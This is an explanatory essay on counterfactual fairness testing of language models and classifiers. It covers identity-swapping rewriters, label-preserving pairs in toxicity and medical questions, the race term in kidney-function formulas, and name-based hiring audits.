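Many of the factual changes are harmless, but some can make a fairness test misleading. In one Wikipedia passage, Queen Victoria becomes King Victor, who never existed. A question-answering system tested on this pair may have a good deal of information about Victoria and none about Victor, so a worse answer about Victor is not necessarily a sign of bias. Qian and colleagues advise against using their method on data for detecting misinformation. They suggest that a future rewriter could identify well-known people and leave references to them unchanged.

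The incomplete changes are more serious for a fairness test. One rewritten passage about a student's career contained "In her second year he neglected his medical studies", which gives one person two genders. Other rewrites were grammatical but strange. A worker who had to specify the age of someone's parents changed "her parents" to "her young adult parents", which drew attention to an age the original did not mention.

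Rewriting a text for a non-binary person can make it ambiguous, because "they" can also refer to someone whose gender the writer has not stated or to several people. PANDA puts non-binary and unspecified gender in a single category, so a pair that changes "he" to "they" may compare a man with a person of unknown gender.

The audit covers only the human rewrites, so it does not give an error rate for the trained model. One expert did check 125 of the model's rewrites and found that the original answer was still correct for 116 of them. Qian and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to errors in the source data. They also describe how a sound rewrite can change the correct answer. For example, "John saw his aunt" does not imply "John saw his uncle", but changing "aunt" to "uncle" makes the sentences identical, so the first now implies the second.

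### Whether training on the rewrites reduced bias

Qian and colleagues used the trained model to rewrite the training text of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and then trained a new version on the rewritten text. With the larger of two training sets, the share of tests showing a significant association between a group and a stereotype fell from 60.0% to 36.7%. On another benchmark, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences about different groups, the share of significant differences fell from 40.6% to 35.7% for gender but rose from 36.4% to 41.7% for age.

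The researchers did not train a version on word-list swaps, so these results can't show whether careful rewriting reduces bias more than those simpler swaps would.

They also introduced the fairscore, the percentage of a classifier's predictions that change when the trained model rewrites the input. A lower score is better. Adapting RoBERTa to its tasks with rewritten examples reduced the average fairscore from 4.66% to 3.23%, but the scores for individual tasks are based on few cases. Every score for film reviews is a multiple of 0.51 points, which implies about 196 reviews, so the improvement from 2.55% to 1.02% is a difference of three predictions. The score worsened from 4.03% to 6.45% on a task about whether one sentence implies another.

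As with CausalFT, the same tool supplied both the training and test examples, so a classifier may have improved partly by learning patterns specific to that tool's rewrites.

### Languages that mark gender on many words

In Spanish, changing "ingeniero" (a male engineer) to "ingeniera" also requires changes to the article and the adjectives. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) automated this in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*. Their method has four steps:

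1. Analyse the sentence, recording each word's dictionary form, its grammatical tag and its links to other words.
2. Change the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other tags have to change.
4. Produce the right form of each word from its dictionary form and new tag.

The third step uses a probability model. Let m be the list of tags, p the parts of speech and T the tree of links between words. Each link joins words i and j and has a type ℓ, such as "adjective describing a noun". Then

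P(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

where the product runs over all the links. The factor ψ is large when two linked words agree in the way the language usually requires. The factor φ equals α, a number above 1, if a word keeps its original tag, and 1 if it does not, which discourages needless changes. Suppose α is 3 and ψ is 20 times larger when "experto" takes the feminine form to match "ingeniera". The feminine form then wins by 20 to 3.

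Native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand for comparison. Apart from the noun changed in step 2, the method produced the right form for about 90% of the words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. This was only slightly better than a few handwritten rules, which achieved 86% and 84%, presumably because most words did not need to change. Of the words that did need a new gender, the method found 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew, compared with 51% and 40% for the rules. The sentences averaged 37 words, so many of them probably still contained an error.

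Some errors arise because the method does not track which words refer to the same person. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), it may make "ingeniero" feminine but leave "escritor" masculine, since two nouns joined by "and" can refer to different people.

Unlike the PANDA study, this one did compare rewriting with word swaps. Zmigrod and colleagues trained language models on the original text with rewritten copies added, and on the original text with swapped copies added. They then compared the probabilities of particular phrases on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the results for "the good engineer" in Spanish:

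| Training text | Preference for the male engineer | Preference for correct grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 3.7 | 3.25 |
| With word swaps | 3.8 | 0.25 |
| With rewrites | 2.0 | 4.05 |

In this example, word swaps left the stereotype in place and nearly removed the model's preference for correct grammar. The paper reports a male preference of 6.2 after the swaps, but the probabilities it lists give 3.8. Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, rewriting reduced the measured stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Word swaps reduced it in only some of the languages.

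### Pairs written and judged by language models

Newer projects use general-purpose language models to write test pairs. *Meta-Fair* (Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o mini to write both prompts in each pair. One pair asks for the key skills of an engineer and then of a Catholic engineer. Llama 3.3 judges whether the answers show bias for ten of the 14 kinds of pair, and the test applies fixed rules to the other four. Under one such rule, the test reports bias if two ratings on a five-point scale differ by at least three points.

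The researchers ran 3,350 pairs on 11 models, and the test reported bias in 29% of the 36,850 results. Two of them then reviewed 670 of the reported cases:

| Verdict of the reviewers | Cases |
|---|---|
| Biased | about 538 |
| Not biased | about 46 |
| Invalid prompts | 57 |
| Invalid answers | 29 |

The first two counts are reconstructed from the paper's percentages. The paper gives a precision of 92%, which excludes the invalid cases. About 80% of all the cases reviewed were valid examples of bias, so roughly one report in five was wrong or unusable.

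The share of invalid prompts reached 18% for yes-or-no questions. In one invalid pair, the second prompt added "from a Taoist perspective" to a request for tips on personal development. That changes the question, so a different answer is reasonable. Llama 3.3's instructions make this harder to detect, because under them a change of identity should not justify any difference between the answers.

Even the pair about engineers is debatable, because mentioning a religion suggests that it matters to the question. A tester can avoid this by naming a group in both prompts. The test reported bias in 42% of results when only one prompt named a group and in 39% when both did, so the extra mention probably doesn't explain most of the reports.

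The review covered only cases that the test had reported, so it can't show how many biased answers the test missed. An earlier experiment gives some idea, because the reviewers labelled every pair, whether or not a model had reported it. On the seven kinds of pair in which the judge saw both answers, Llama 3.3 found 67% of the biased cases, and 76% of its reports were correct.

Both models are now old, and current ones probably write cleaner prompts, but automatic verdicts still need checking. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would comply with reworded harmful requests, and people confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that automatic classifiers had reported.

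*GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) takes a more traditional approach and builds its test sentences from templates and mutation rules. It scores the sentences for fluency, using GPT-2, and for similarity, but reports no human ratings of validity. Some of its examples suggest that it needs such ratings. In one, "beginner" becomes "senior", which may change a person's experience as well as their age. In another, "is recognized" becomes "is not recognized", which reverses the sentence's meaning.

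### Changes that come from the rewriter

A fluent rewrite can contain changes that have nothing to do with identity. When the PANDA model turned Queen Victoria into King Victor, it also corrected the spelling of "prescence". It corrected a misspelling that the passage was quoting too, but left the "[sic]" that marked it. In another passage, it added missing capital letters. If a tester used these pairs on a program that grades essays, the program might give the rewritten version a higher mark for its spelling, and the test would report the difference as bias.

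Stereotypes introduced by the rewriting are harder to spot. A language model asked for a male version of the bakery application might write that Daniel "owns and runs" the bakery, where the original says only that Emma runs it. Ownership is a good reason to approve a loan, so if the bank's model then accepts Daniel and refuses Emma, the result is a false positive caused by the language model's bias.

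The rewriter can also hide discrimination. Suppose a hiring model marks down any CV that contains the word "women's", and an applicant's CV says she was captain of the women's chess club. The rewriter might change this to "chess club captain" in both the female and male versions. The model would then score the two versions the same, and the test would miss the penalty on her real CV.

### Rewriting without changing the identity

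A tester can estimate how much the rewriting itself affects decisions by having the same rewriter reword the text without changing the person's identity, then counting how often the decision changes. Submitting the unaltered text twice also helps because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a language model may answer identical prompts differently, even with settings that always select the most probable next word.

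The results for 1,000 loan applications might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Comparison | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Original submitted twice | 10 |
| Original and a rewrite with the same identity | 45 |
| Original and a rewrite with a new identity | 60 |

Without the control, the tester would report that 6% of decisions depend on identity. Subtracting the changes seen in the control leaves only 15 of 1,000 decisions, or 1.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The tester can also check the direction of the changes. If rewriting merely disturbs the model, about as many decisions should improve as get worse, at least when the model approves and refuses equally often, so disturbance alone would not explain changes that mostly favour men.

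The subtraction is fair only if both rewrites alter the text to a similar degree. Changing the identity usually requires more edits, so the control should also replace some words, for instance by giving Emma another woman's name, although a name can suggest other traits too.

A tester could also compare the two rewrites. Corrected spelling would appear in both, so it could not explain a difference. But the word "women's" would be missing from both, so the tester still needs the original. If the model rejects the original CV and accepts the rewrite with the same identity, the tester should look at what the rewriter removed.

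None of these comparisons would reveal that only Daniel owns his bakery, because the addition appears only when the identity changes. To look for such additions, testers can hide the names, pronouns and other identity words in both rewrites and ask readers to guess which one describes the man. If readers guess correctly more often than chance, the rewrites contain other clues to identity.

Existing methods are enough to run these controls. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) already includes paraphrasing among its changes to the input. But the fairscore counts every changed prediction, including those that rewriting alone would cause, and none of the 14 kinds of pair in *Meta-Fair* rewrites a prompt while keeping the identity the same. Until someone measures how much rewriting alone changes a model's output, it is unclear how much of the bias reported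 using the fairscore or *Meta-Fair* comes from the models under test.

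## Medical questions and abusive comments in which the right answer changes

A rewriter can change someone's identity perfectly and still produce an invalid pair, because the right answer may depend on the identity. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and y(x) the correct one. A counterfactual fairness test expects f(x) = f(x′), but this is reasonable only under one condition:

f(x) should equal f(x′) only if y(x) = y(x′)

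In other words, the change has to be label-preserving. When it isn't, the test can go wrong in both directions:

| | Right answer stays the same | Right answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Model gives the same answer twice** | Passes, and both answers may be right | Passes, but at least one answer is wrong |
| **Model gives two different answers** | Reported, and at least one answer is wrong | Reported, but both answers may be right |

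This condition makes the test less appealing. A tester still doesn't need to know the right decision, but does need to know whether it differs between the two members of a pair. Retraining methods that give both members the same label, such as CausalFT, also require this knowledge.

### Comments that are abusive about only one group

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find rude or abusive comments. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), Garg, Perot and colleagues found that one such classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They proposed a requirement called counterfactual token fairness. If x′ is a copy of comment x with one identity word swapped for another, the two toxicity scores must be close:

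|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

ε is a small tolerance. The gap, which measures how far a classifier falls short, is the difference in scores averaged over all the swaps.

They recognised that some pairs should get different scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, while "That's so straight" is not. They called such pairs asymmetric and warned that demanding equal scores for them could harm the more vulnerable group.

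To avoid most asymmetric pairs, they concentrated on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, because few swaps make a harmless comment toxic. When a comment is toxic only because it attacks a vulnerable group, most swaps make it harmless, which changes the right answer. They also used only comments of about ten words or fewer, because swaps more often make sense in short texts.

The table shows the gaps for several ways of training the classifier. The methods in the last two rows penalize the classifier during training for giving a comment and its swapped copy different scores.

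| Training method | Gap on non-toxic comments | Gap on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.241 |
| One placeholder for all identity words | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Penalty on all pairs | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Penalty on pairs from non-toxic comments only | 0.012 | 0.029 |

In the last row, the researchers had left toxic comments out of the penalty so that the classifier could still tell asymmetric pairs apart. The classifier gave these pairs nearly equal scores anyway, because it had learnt to represent the identity words almost identically and used the same representations for every comment. Filtering the training pairs therefore did not limit the effect of training to the pairs that were kept.

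With a stronger penalty on all pairs, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart, and that none of the 20 did. Asymmetric pairs therefore account for about a third of the new misses. The other 56 need another explanation.

The filter keeps some invalid pairs and removes some valid ones. Garg and colleagues point out that a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when it refers to "white power" instead. The filter keeps this pair, so a classifier that scores both comments correctly gets a worse result. The filter also removes toxic comments, many of which are equally abusive whichever group they name. A classifier could therefore catch hatred of one religion, miss the same hatred of another and still do well on the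 test.

Template sentences such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE" partly address this problem, since the adjective alone determines whether the sentence is toxic. On toxic template sentences, the ordinary classifier had a gap of 0.061, compared with 0.241 on real toxic comments. Much of the larger gap may have been warranted, or the template insults may have been so blunt that the classifier detected them whatever the name.

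### Using likelihood to find asymmetric pairs

*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) proposes a filter that does not depend on the original label. It uses GPT-2 to estimate the probability P of each sentence and keeps the swapped version only if

P(x) ≤ P(x′)

The idea is that stereotyped abuse is more probable about the group it usually targets, so swapping in another group lowers the probability. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) used the same rule. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applied it to 2,649 Dutch comments and obtained 49,104 altered ones. Its example is "all Moroccans should go back to their country". According to the study, the rule should favour "Turks" over "Germans" as a replacement, because people in the Netherlands often direct this kind of abuse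 at Turks.

One weakness is that the result depends on which sentence comes first. If the sentence about Moroccans is more probable than the one about Germans, the rule rejects the swap from Moroccans to Germans but accepts the reverse. But the order doesn't affect whether the two sentences deserve the same label. The rule also relies on what people usually write, which is not the same as what is abusive. If a test leaves out an insult because it is unusual, it can't show whether the classifier would catch it.

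Asking people instead of a language model does not guarantee a clear answer. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), participants disagreed substantially about which pairs a fair toxicity classifier should treat equally. The paper warns against using its labels directly in high-stakes applications and recommends reassessing such labels periodically, because language and social attitudes change.

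### Examination questions with a different patient

Medical exams have an answer key, which should make it easier to tell whether a change matters. In *DiversityMedQA*, Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) altered the patients in questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. They changed gender by swapping every word that revealed it, and specified ethnicity by adding an opening sentence such as "The patient is of African descent."

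The researchers needed to remove questions whose correct answer would be altered by the change. They used GPT-4 to identify these questions, giving it a few worked examples of the reasoning. They then cleaned the remaining questions by hand, removing, among others, those that already mentioned ethnicity.

| | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the original test set | 1,273 | 1,273 |
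| Removed by GPT-4 | 602 | 608 |
| Kept by GPT-4 | 671 | 665 |
| Left after cleaning by hand | 540 | 567 |
| Added from MedQA's training set | 501 | 501 |
| Final number | 1,041 | 1,068 |

Fewer than half of the original test questions were left after filtering. Rawat and colleagues had no medical professionals on their team, and they acknowledge that some questions specific to one group may remain.

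Many medical questions involve pregnancy or organs that only one sex has, so it is plausible that gender matters in a large share of them. It is much less plausible that a patient's ethnicity would change the correct answer in 608 examination questions, or 48% of them. GPT-4 probably removed many questions that would have made good tests.

A swap can also make a question easier without changing the right answer. One of the published examples describes a 68-year-old man with pain in his side and a blocked ureter, and asks for the likely cause. If an enlarged prostate were among the answer choices, the female version would have one fewer plausible option. A model might then do better on the female version without being biased.

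Rawat and colleagues tested five models, all since surpassed by newer ones, and found no significant difference in accuracy between male and female patients. They report significant differences by ethnicity only for Llama 3 8B, a small model. Its accuracy fell from 36.3% on the original questions to 30.5% when the patient was of African descent.

The same model's share also fell to 33.1% when the patient was "of Caucasian descent". More than half of the drop for African patients might therefore come from the extra sentence rather than the ethnicity it mentions. The significance tests in this comparison seem to treat five answers to the same question as independent evidence. The drop for African patients remains significant when each question counts once, but the drop for Caucasian patients does not.

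A model can be equally accurate on the original and gender-swapped questions even if many of its answers change, just as equal hiring rates can hide the two flipsets in FlipTest. Of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong in at least one version, it got only 57% wrong in both. Some of this difference must be random variation. The researchers could have measured how much by comparing the five answers they collected for each version, but they do not report this.

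### Warranted and unwarranted differences in clinical studies

Another way to avoid the problem is to write cases in which identity should not matter. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), clinicians used standard textbooks and guidelines to write descriptions of patients for whom the first steps of diagnosis should be the same for either sex. The researchers sorted differences between the lists of possible diagnoses into three tiers rather than treating them all as equally serious. Cases written by clinicians give better grounds for assuming y(x) = y(x′) than a language model's judgement does, but they take expert time to write and limit the test to conditions the experts choose.

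*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses six cases of two kinds, which the researchers drafted with Claude's help and no clinician reviewed. One patient is having a sickle cell crisis. In the United States, the disease is much more common among Black people, so race affects how likely the diagnosis is. But once a doctor has made the diagnosis, race is no reason to give less pain relief. Changing the patient's race is therefore label-preserving for a question about treatment, but not for one about the likely diagnosis. Even on a treatment question, a model might still give a less confident answer for a white patient because the case is unusual.

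The other cases come from Q-Pain, a published set of descriptions, each with a reference answer. The audit used the 50 whose reference answer is to offer an opioid and left out the five whose answer is not to. It can therefore detect whether a model withholds justified pain relief from some group, but not whether it offers opioids too readily to some group, because the audit includes no case in which refusing is right.

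*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds a description of race and sex to an otherwise unchanged case and measures changes in the model's answer separately from stereotypes in its explanation. This separation is useful because a model might answer both versions correctly but justify one answer with a false claim about race. However, adding the patient's sex can change the right answer even when the other clinical facts stay the same, because sex can be medically relevant.

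Large audits tend to judge the overall pattern instead of each pair. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social characteristics. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. Clinical reasoning and guidelines did not support the differences, and a sixfold difference is hard to justify even if a few of the recommendations were sensible.

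Smaller differences are harder to interpret. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* swaps the race and sex of emergency patients and reports the average urgency that models assigned, with lower numbers meaning more urgent. Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 2.71 for Black men and 3.10 for Asian men. These averages show that the model responded to race, but a reader would need the individual cases to tell whether race was ever relevant.

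Judging long answers may require several kinds of expertise. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), physicians, health equity experts and members of the public rated medical answers for bias. A physician can judge whether a difference is clinically correct, while a patient may be better able to notice that an answer is condescending.

### Labelling pairs instead of discarding them

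A tester can also keep the pairs in which identity matters and give them a different test. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ in race (Black or white) or gender. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted them according to a policy that the researchers had developed with experts:

| Label | What it requires | All pairs | Health questions |
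|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The same advice, depth and tone | 1,737 | 881 |
| Dependent | An answer that uses the race or gender | 379 | 87 |
| Agnostic | Either approach is acceptable | 466 | 176 |

Only 8% of the health questions were dependent, whereas GPT-4 removed about 47% of the questions from *DiversityMedQA*. The two rates are not directly comparable because the questions come from different sources and the labels follow different policies, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that GPT-4's filter was too broad.

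Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. Demir and colleagues tested one reward model on the invariant pairs, giving it identical answers to both prompts in a pair. It scored the answer higher with the white person's prompt in 69% of comparisons, and with the man's prompt in 74%. Ordinary training with this reward model made the language model more helpful but also widened the differences in how it treated the two prompts.

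For dependent pairs, a judging model can give a high mark only if it can identify something in the answer, such as a piece of advice, that improves on a reply written without regard to the person's race or gender. Merely mentioning the trait is not enough, and stereotypes lower the mark. This standard is stricter than allowing the answers to differ, though other language models do the judging.

Demir and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of all three kinds of pair, but encouraged similar answers only for the invariant ones. These models maintained the quality of their answers to the dependent prompts. The toxicity classifier, by contrast, lost its ability to distinguish asymmetric pairs, even though the penalty applied only to pairs from non-toxic comments. One likely reason for the difference is that the newer models' training still included prompts where identity mattered.

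The researchers say the labels express "contestable normative claims" about when identity should affect an answer. They plan to release the pairs but not the scoring rules, to avoid presenting their own view as the truth. This caution is reasonable, but withholding the rules will make their results harder to check.

### Testing whether models notice relevant differences

A model that gives everyone the same answer will pass any test that requires equal answers. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded ignoring differences between groups. They built eight benchmarks to test whether a model can tell when those differences matter. Each has 1,000 questions in which the groups should be treated differently and 1,000 in which they should be treated alike.

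Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts. For instance, American law lets a synagogue hiring an executive director restrict its search to Reform Jews, and the model has to recognise this exception. The other four are normative and depend on values. One question concerns who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota tribal member or a white American.

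Let A be the number of difference questions that the model answers correctly, and W the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly singles out a group. The two measures are:

DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + W)

A model that always recommends equal treatment has a DiffAware score of 0. One that always singles out a group might get A = 900, but W would be 1,000, so its CtxtAware score would be only 0.47. A good model scores high on both measures.

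GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored between 0.95 and 1 on two ordinary fairness tests. One checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a passage does not answer the question, and the other whether it makes the same yes-or-no decision about people from different groups. On the new benchmarks, the same models rarely scored above 0.75. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its DiffAware score, sometimes by making it retract a correct factual statement.

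Newer models have the same difficulty. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten models on the four normative benchmarks. The table gives GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware scores as percentages. In the two-stage method, the model first decides whether group membership is relevant and then answers the question.

| Subject of the questions | Direct answer | Told to be unbiased | Two-stage method |
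|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 | 0.0 | 41.9 |
| Offensive statements | 27.1 | 8.9 | 43.6 |
| Affirmative action | 76.8 | 4.8 | 89.7 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 | 2.1 | 55.8 |

The two-stage method looks like a clear improvement only if the equal-treatment questions are left out. With them included, accuracy rose on the first two subjects and fell on the last two. On affirmative action, the model mostly replaced one default with another. In the first stage, it judged group membership relevant to 97% of the questions, when the correct share was 50%. Based on the reported scores, its accuracy on the equal-treatment questions fell from 44% to about 14%.

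The scores also depend heavily on wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B's DiffAware score for affirmative action ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 combinations of prompts. A single score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in use.

A more basic problem is that people disagree about what counts as a correct answer. One affirmative action question, for example, is whether anyone should make a greater effort to increase the number of Black or white management analysts. The benchmark counts "no additional effort" as wrong if Black people are underrepresented, but many people would defend that answer. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values, and suggest that users choose benchmarks that suit their purpose. A low score on these questions may therefore reflect either a failure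 to notice a relevant difference or a disagreement about how to respond to it.

### When bias passes as expertise

The benchmark does not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, and filters such as the one in *DiversityMedQA* remove questions that involve them. Prejudice can most easily be mistaken for medical knowledge in these cases. A doctor might recognise a rude answer as biased but accept a false statement about physiology. *Same child, different risk* describes an earlier study by Omiye and colleagues, in which four commercial language models repeated discredited claims about racial differences.

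Using a language model as the filter makes this worse. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly believes that a drug works differently in Black patients. It would judge that ethnicity affects the answer to a question about the drug and remove that question. The test would then fail to detect the false belief, and two of the five models tested with *DiversityMedQA* were versions of GPT-4. Clinicians doing the filtering would be less likely to share the tested model's mistakes, but they can also learn a rule that their profession later abandons.

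This happened with kidney function, which doctors usually estimate from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A high level suggests that the kidneys are filtering poorly. Formulas with a race term were standard for more than two decades. Two common ones raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2% and 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* that data had suggested consistently higher creatinine levels in American adults with African ancestry.

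Suppose the second formula gives a white patient an estimate of 55. A Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level would have an estimate of 55 × 1.159 = 63.7. A value below 60 can indicate chronic kidney disease, so the white patient might get a diagnosis that the Black patient would not.

In 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider the race term. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that after ten months of work, the task force recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a 2021 formula without race. That formula gives the two patients the same estimate.

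This reverses the result of a fairness test, even though the patients and the model's answers stay the same. Before the change, y(x) and y(x′) differed, so a filter would have discarded the pair, and a test that kept it would have flagged a model as unfair for following the standard formula. After the change, a model that still adds 15.9% fails a valid test.

*Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that simply deleting the race term makes estimates of kidney function too low for Black adults on average. The developers of the 2021 formula therefore recalculated its other terms. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects that an estimate of 75 from the new formula still corresponds to different measured kidney function in Black and non-Black patients. Defenders of removing race reply that it is a poor basis for a biological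 calculation because it is a social category that clinicians apply inconsistently.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as the correct answer. If the correct answer is the best prediction from creatinine and race, the objection has some merit, and the answers for the two patients may still differ. If it is the estimate that current guidelines prescribe, the two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues cite other medical research in which models that ignored race were worse at correcting racial disparities, so leaving race out is not always fairer.

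According to *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health*, a lower estimate of kidney function may lead to an earlier referral or a place on a transplant list, but it may also prevent someone from donating a kidney or receiving certain drugs used in scans. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* studied 21,617 adults in Amsterdam and found that the new formula identified modestly more kidney disease among people of African ancestry, with almost no change in classification overall. The choice of formula matters most for people near a threshold, whose diagnosis is also most likely to change when race is swapped.

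Testers may be able to avoid choosing between the creatinine formulas by using cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Estimates based on cystatin C do not seem to depend on race, so if both records include a cystatin C result, a tester could change the patient's race and expect the same estimate. However, the test costs more and fewer laboratories offer it.

Where no such measurement exists, a tester can keep the disputed pairs, record which guideline each label comes from and its date, and relabel them when the guideline changes. For numerical answers, the tester can also compare the model's difference with the one that the guideline supports:

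f(x′) − f(x) should equal y(x′) − y(x)

Under the old formula, the Black patient's estimate should be 8.7 higher than the white patient's. If a model gave the Black patient 75 instead of 63.7, neither version of the formula would justify the extra 11.3. A filter that discarded every pair in which race mattered would miss this error because it would discard the pair.

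## Names and faces that change more than one trait

A tester can change a patient's race in an examination question by editing one sentence, but many real inputs don't state the protected attribute. Job applications seldom mention race, and a photograph has no field for gender or skin colour. The tester therefore has to change something that suggests the attribute, such as an applicant's name or a face. Names and faces also suggest other traits, so the two inputs in a pair may differ in apparent social class, age or hairstyle as well.

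### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

Economists used names to test employers long before anyone tested a language model this way. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. They usually answered each advertisement with two stronger and two weaker résumés, and put a Black-sounding name on one résumé in each pair. Because they assigned the names at random, applicants with Black and white names were equally qualified on average. Those with white names received about one callback for every 10 résumés and those with Black names about one for every 15, a difference as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience.

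Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names for their résumé experiment from Massachusetts birth certificates, selecting those far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many respondents did not recognise as Black.

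An employer who ignores Lakisha's résumé may be reacting to the family background her name suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the callback rate for each name with the education of the mothers who chose it and found little relationship. They also assigned addresses at random, and an address in a wealthy neighbourhood didn't help Black applicants more than white ones, as it should have if employers took a Black name as a sign of a poor background.

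### What else a first name suggests

*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) gives stronger reasons to worry that changing a name to signal a different race also changes the class it signals. In New York birth records, DaQuan and Jabari were equally associated with race, with about 92% of the children given each name having Black mothers. But only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari.

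Gaddis asked 7,881 people in the United States which race they associated with various names. The table shows how often they gave the expected answer.

| Education of mothers who chose the name | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

(The figures for white names are low partly because some appeared with Black or Hispanic surnames.)

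The two columns run in opposite directions, so a tester who keeps only the names whose race people recognise best will tend to choose Black names from less educated families and white names from more educated ones. A pretest meant to ensure that the names convey race can therefore widen the difference in class. Testers had checked how people perceived the names in only 17.5% of the 89 name-based audits that Gaddis found.

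Suppose employers call back applicants at these invented rates:

| | Names from less educated families | Names from more educated families |
|---|---|---|
| **White names** | 8% | 10% |
| **Black names** | 6% | 8% |

A test that uses the most recognisable names compares 6% with 10%, a gap of four points. Within either class the gap is two points, so half of the apparent race effect comes from class. If employers cared only about class, the same test would wrongly indicate racial discrimination.

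Matching the names for class would correct this, but people are less likely to recognise Jabari than DaQuan as a Black name. If 60% of employers recognise a name as Black and their callback rate for it is five percentage points lower, the gap measured across all employers is only three points.

### Language models as recruiters

Researchers now run similar tests on language models. The largest recent one, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list and from a later field experiment, and gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications. GPT-3.5, from 2023, had a callback rate 2.12 percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black ones. None of the later models significantly favoured white applicants, and several favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 points.

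Gao and colleagues did not control for class, so GPT-3.5 may have penalised the class that the Black names suggested. Class is a weaker explanation for the reversal in later models, which preferred Black applicants, because a penalty for lower-class names would have reduced that preference. Class could explain the reversal only if the later models favoured people who seemed disadvantaged.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, chose 40 full names, five for each combination of race and gender, from a database of names that other researchers had validated as signals of both traits. They tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher on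 a five-point scale, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that, even with validated names, their design can't separate race from the social status a name suggests. A result close to zero could therefore come from two effects that cancel, such as a preference for Black applicants and a penalty for names that suggest poverty.

The researchers also found an invalid comparison in their own work. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points relative to white applicants. But the two groups had different applications, and comparing them on the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

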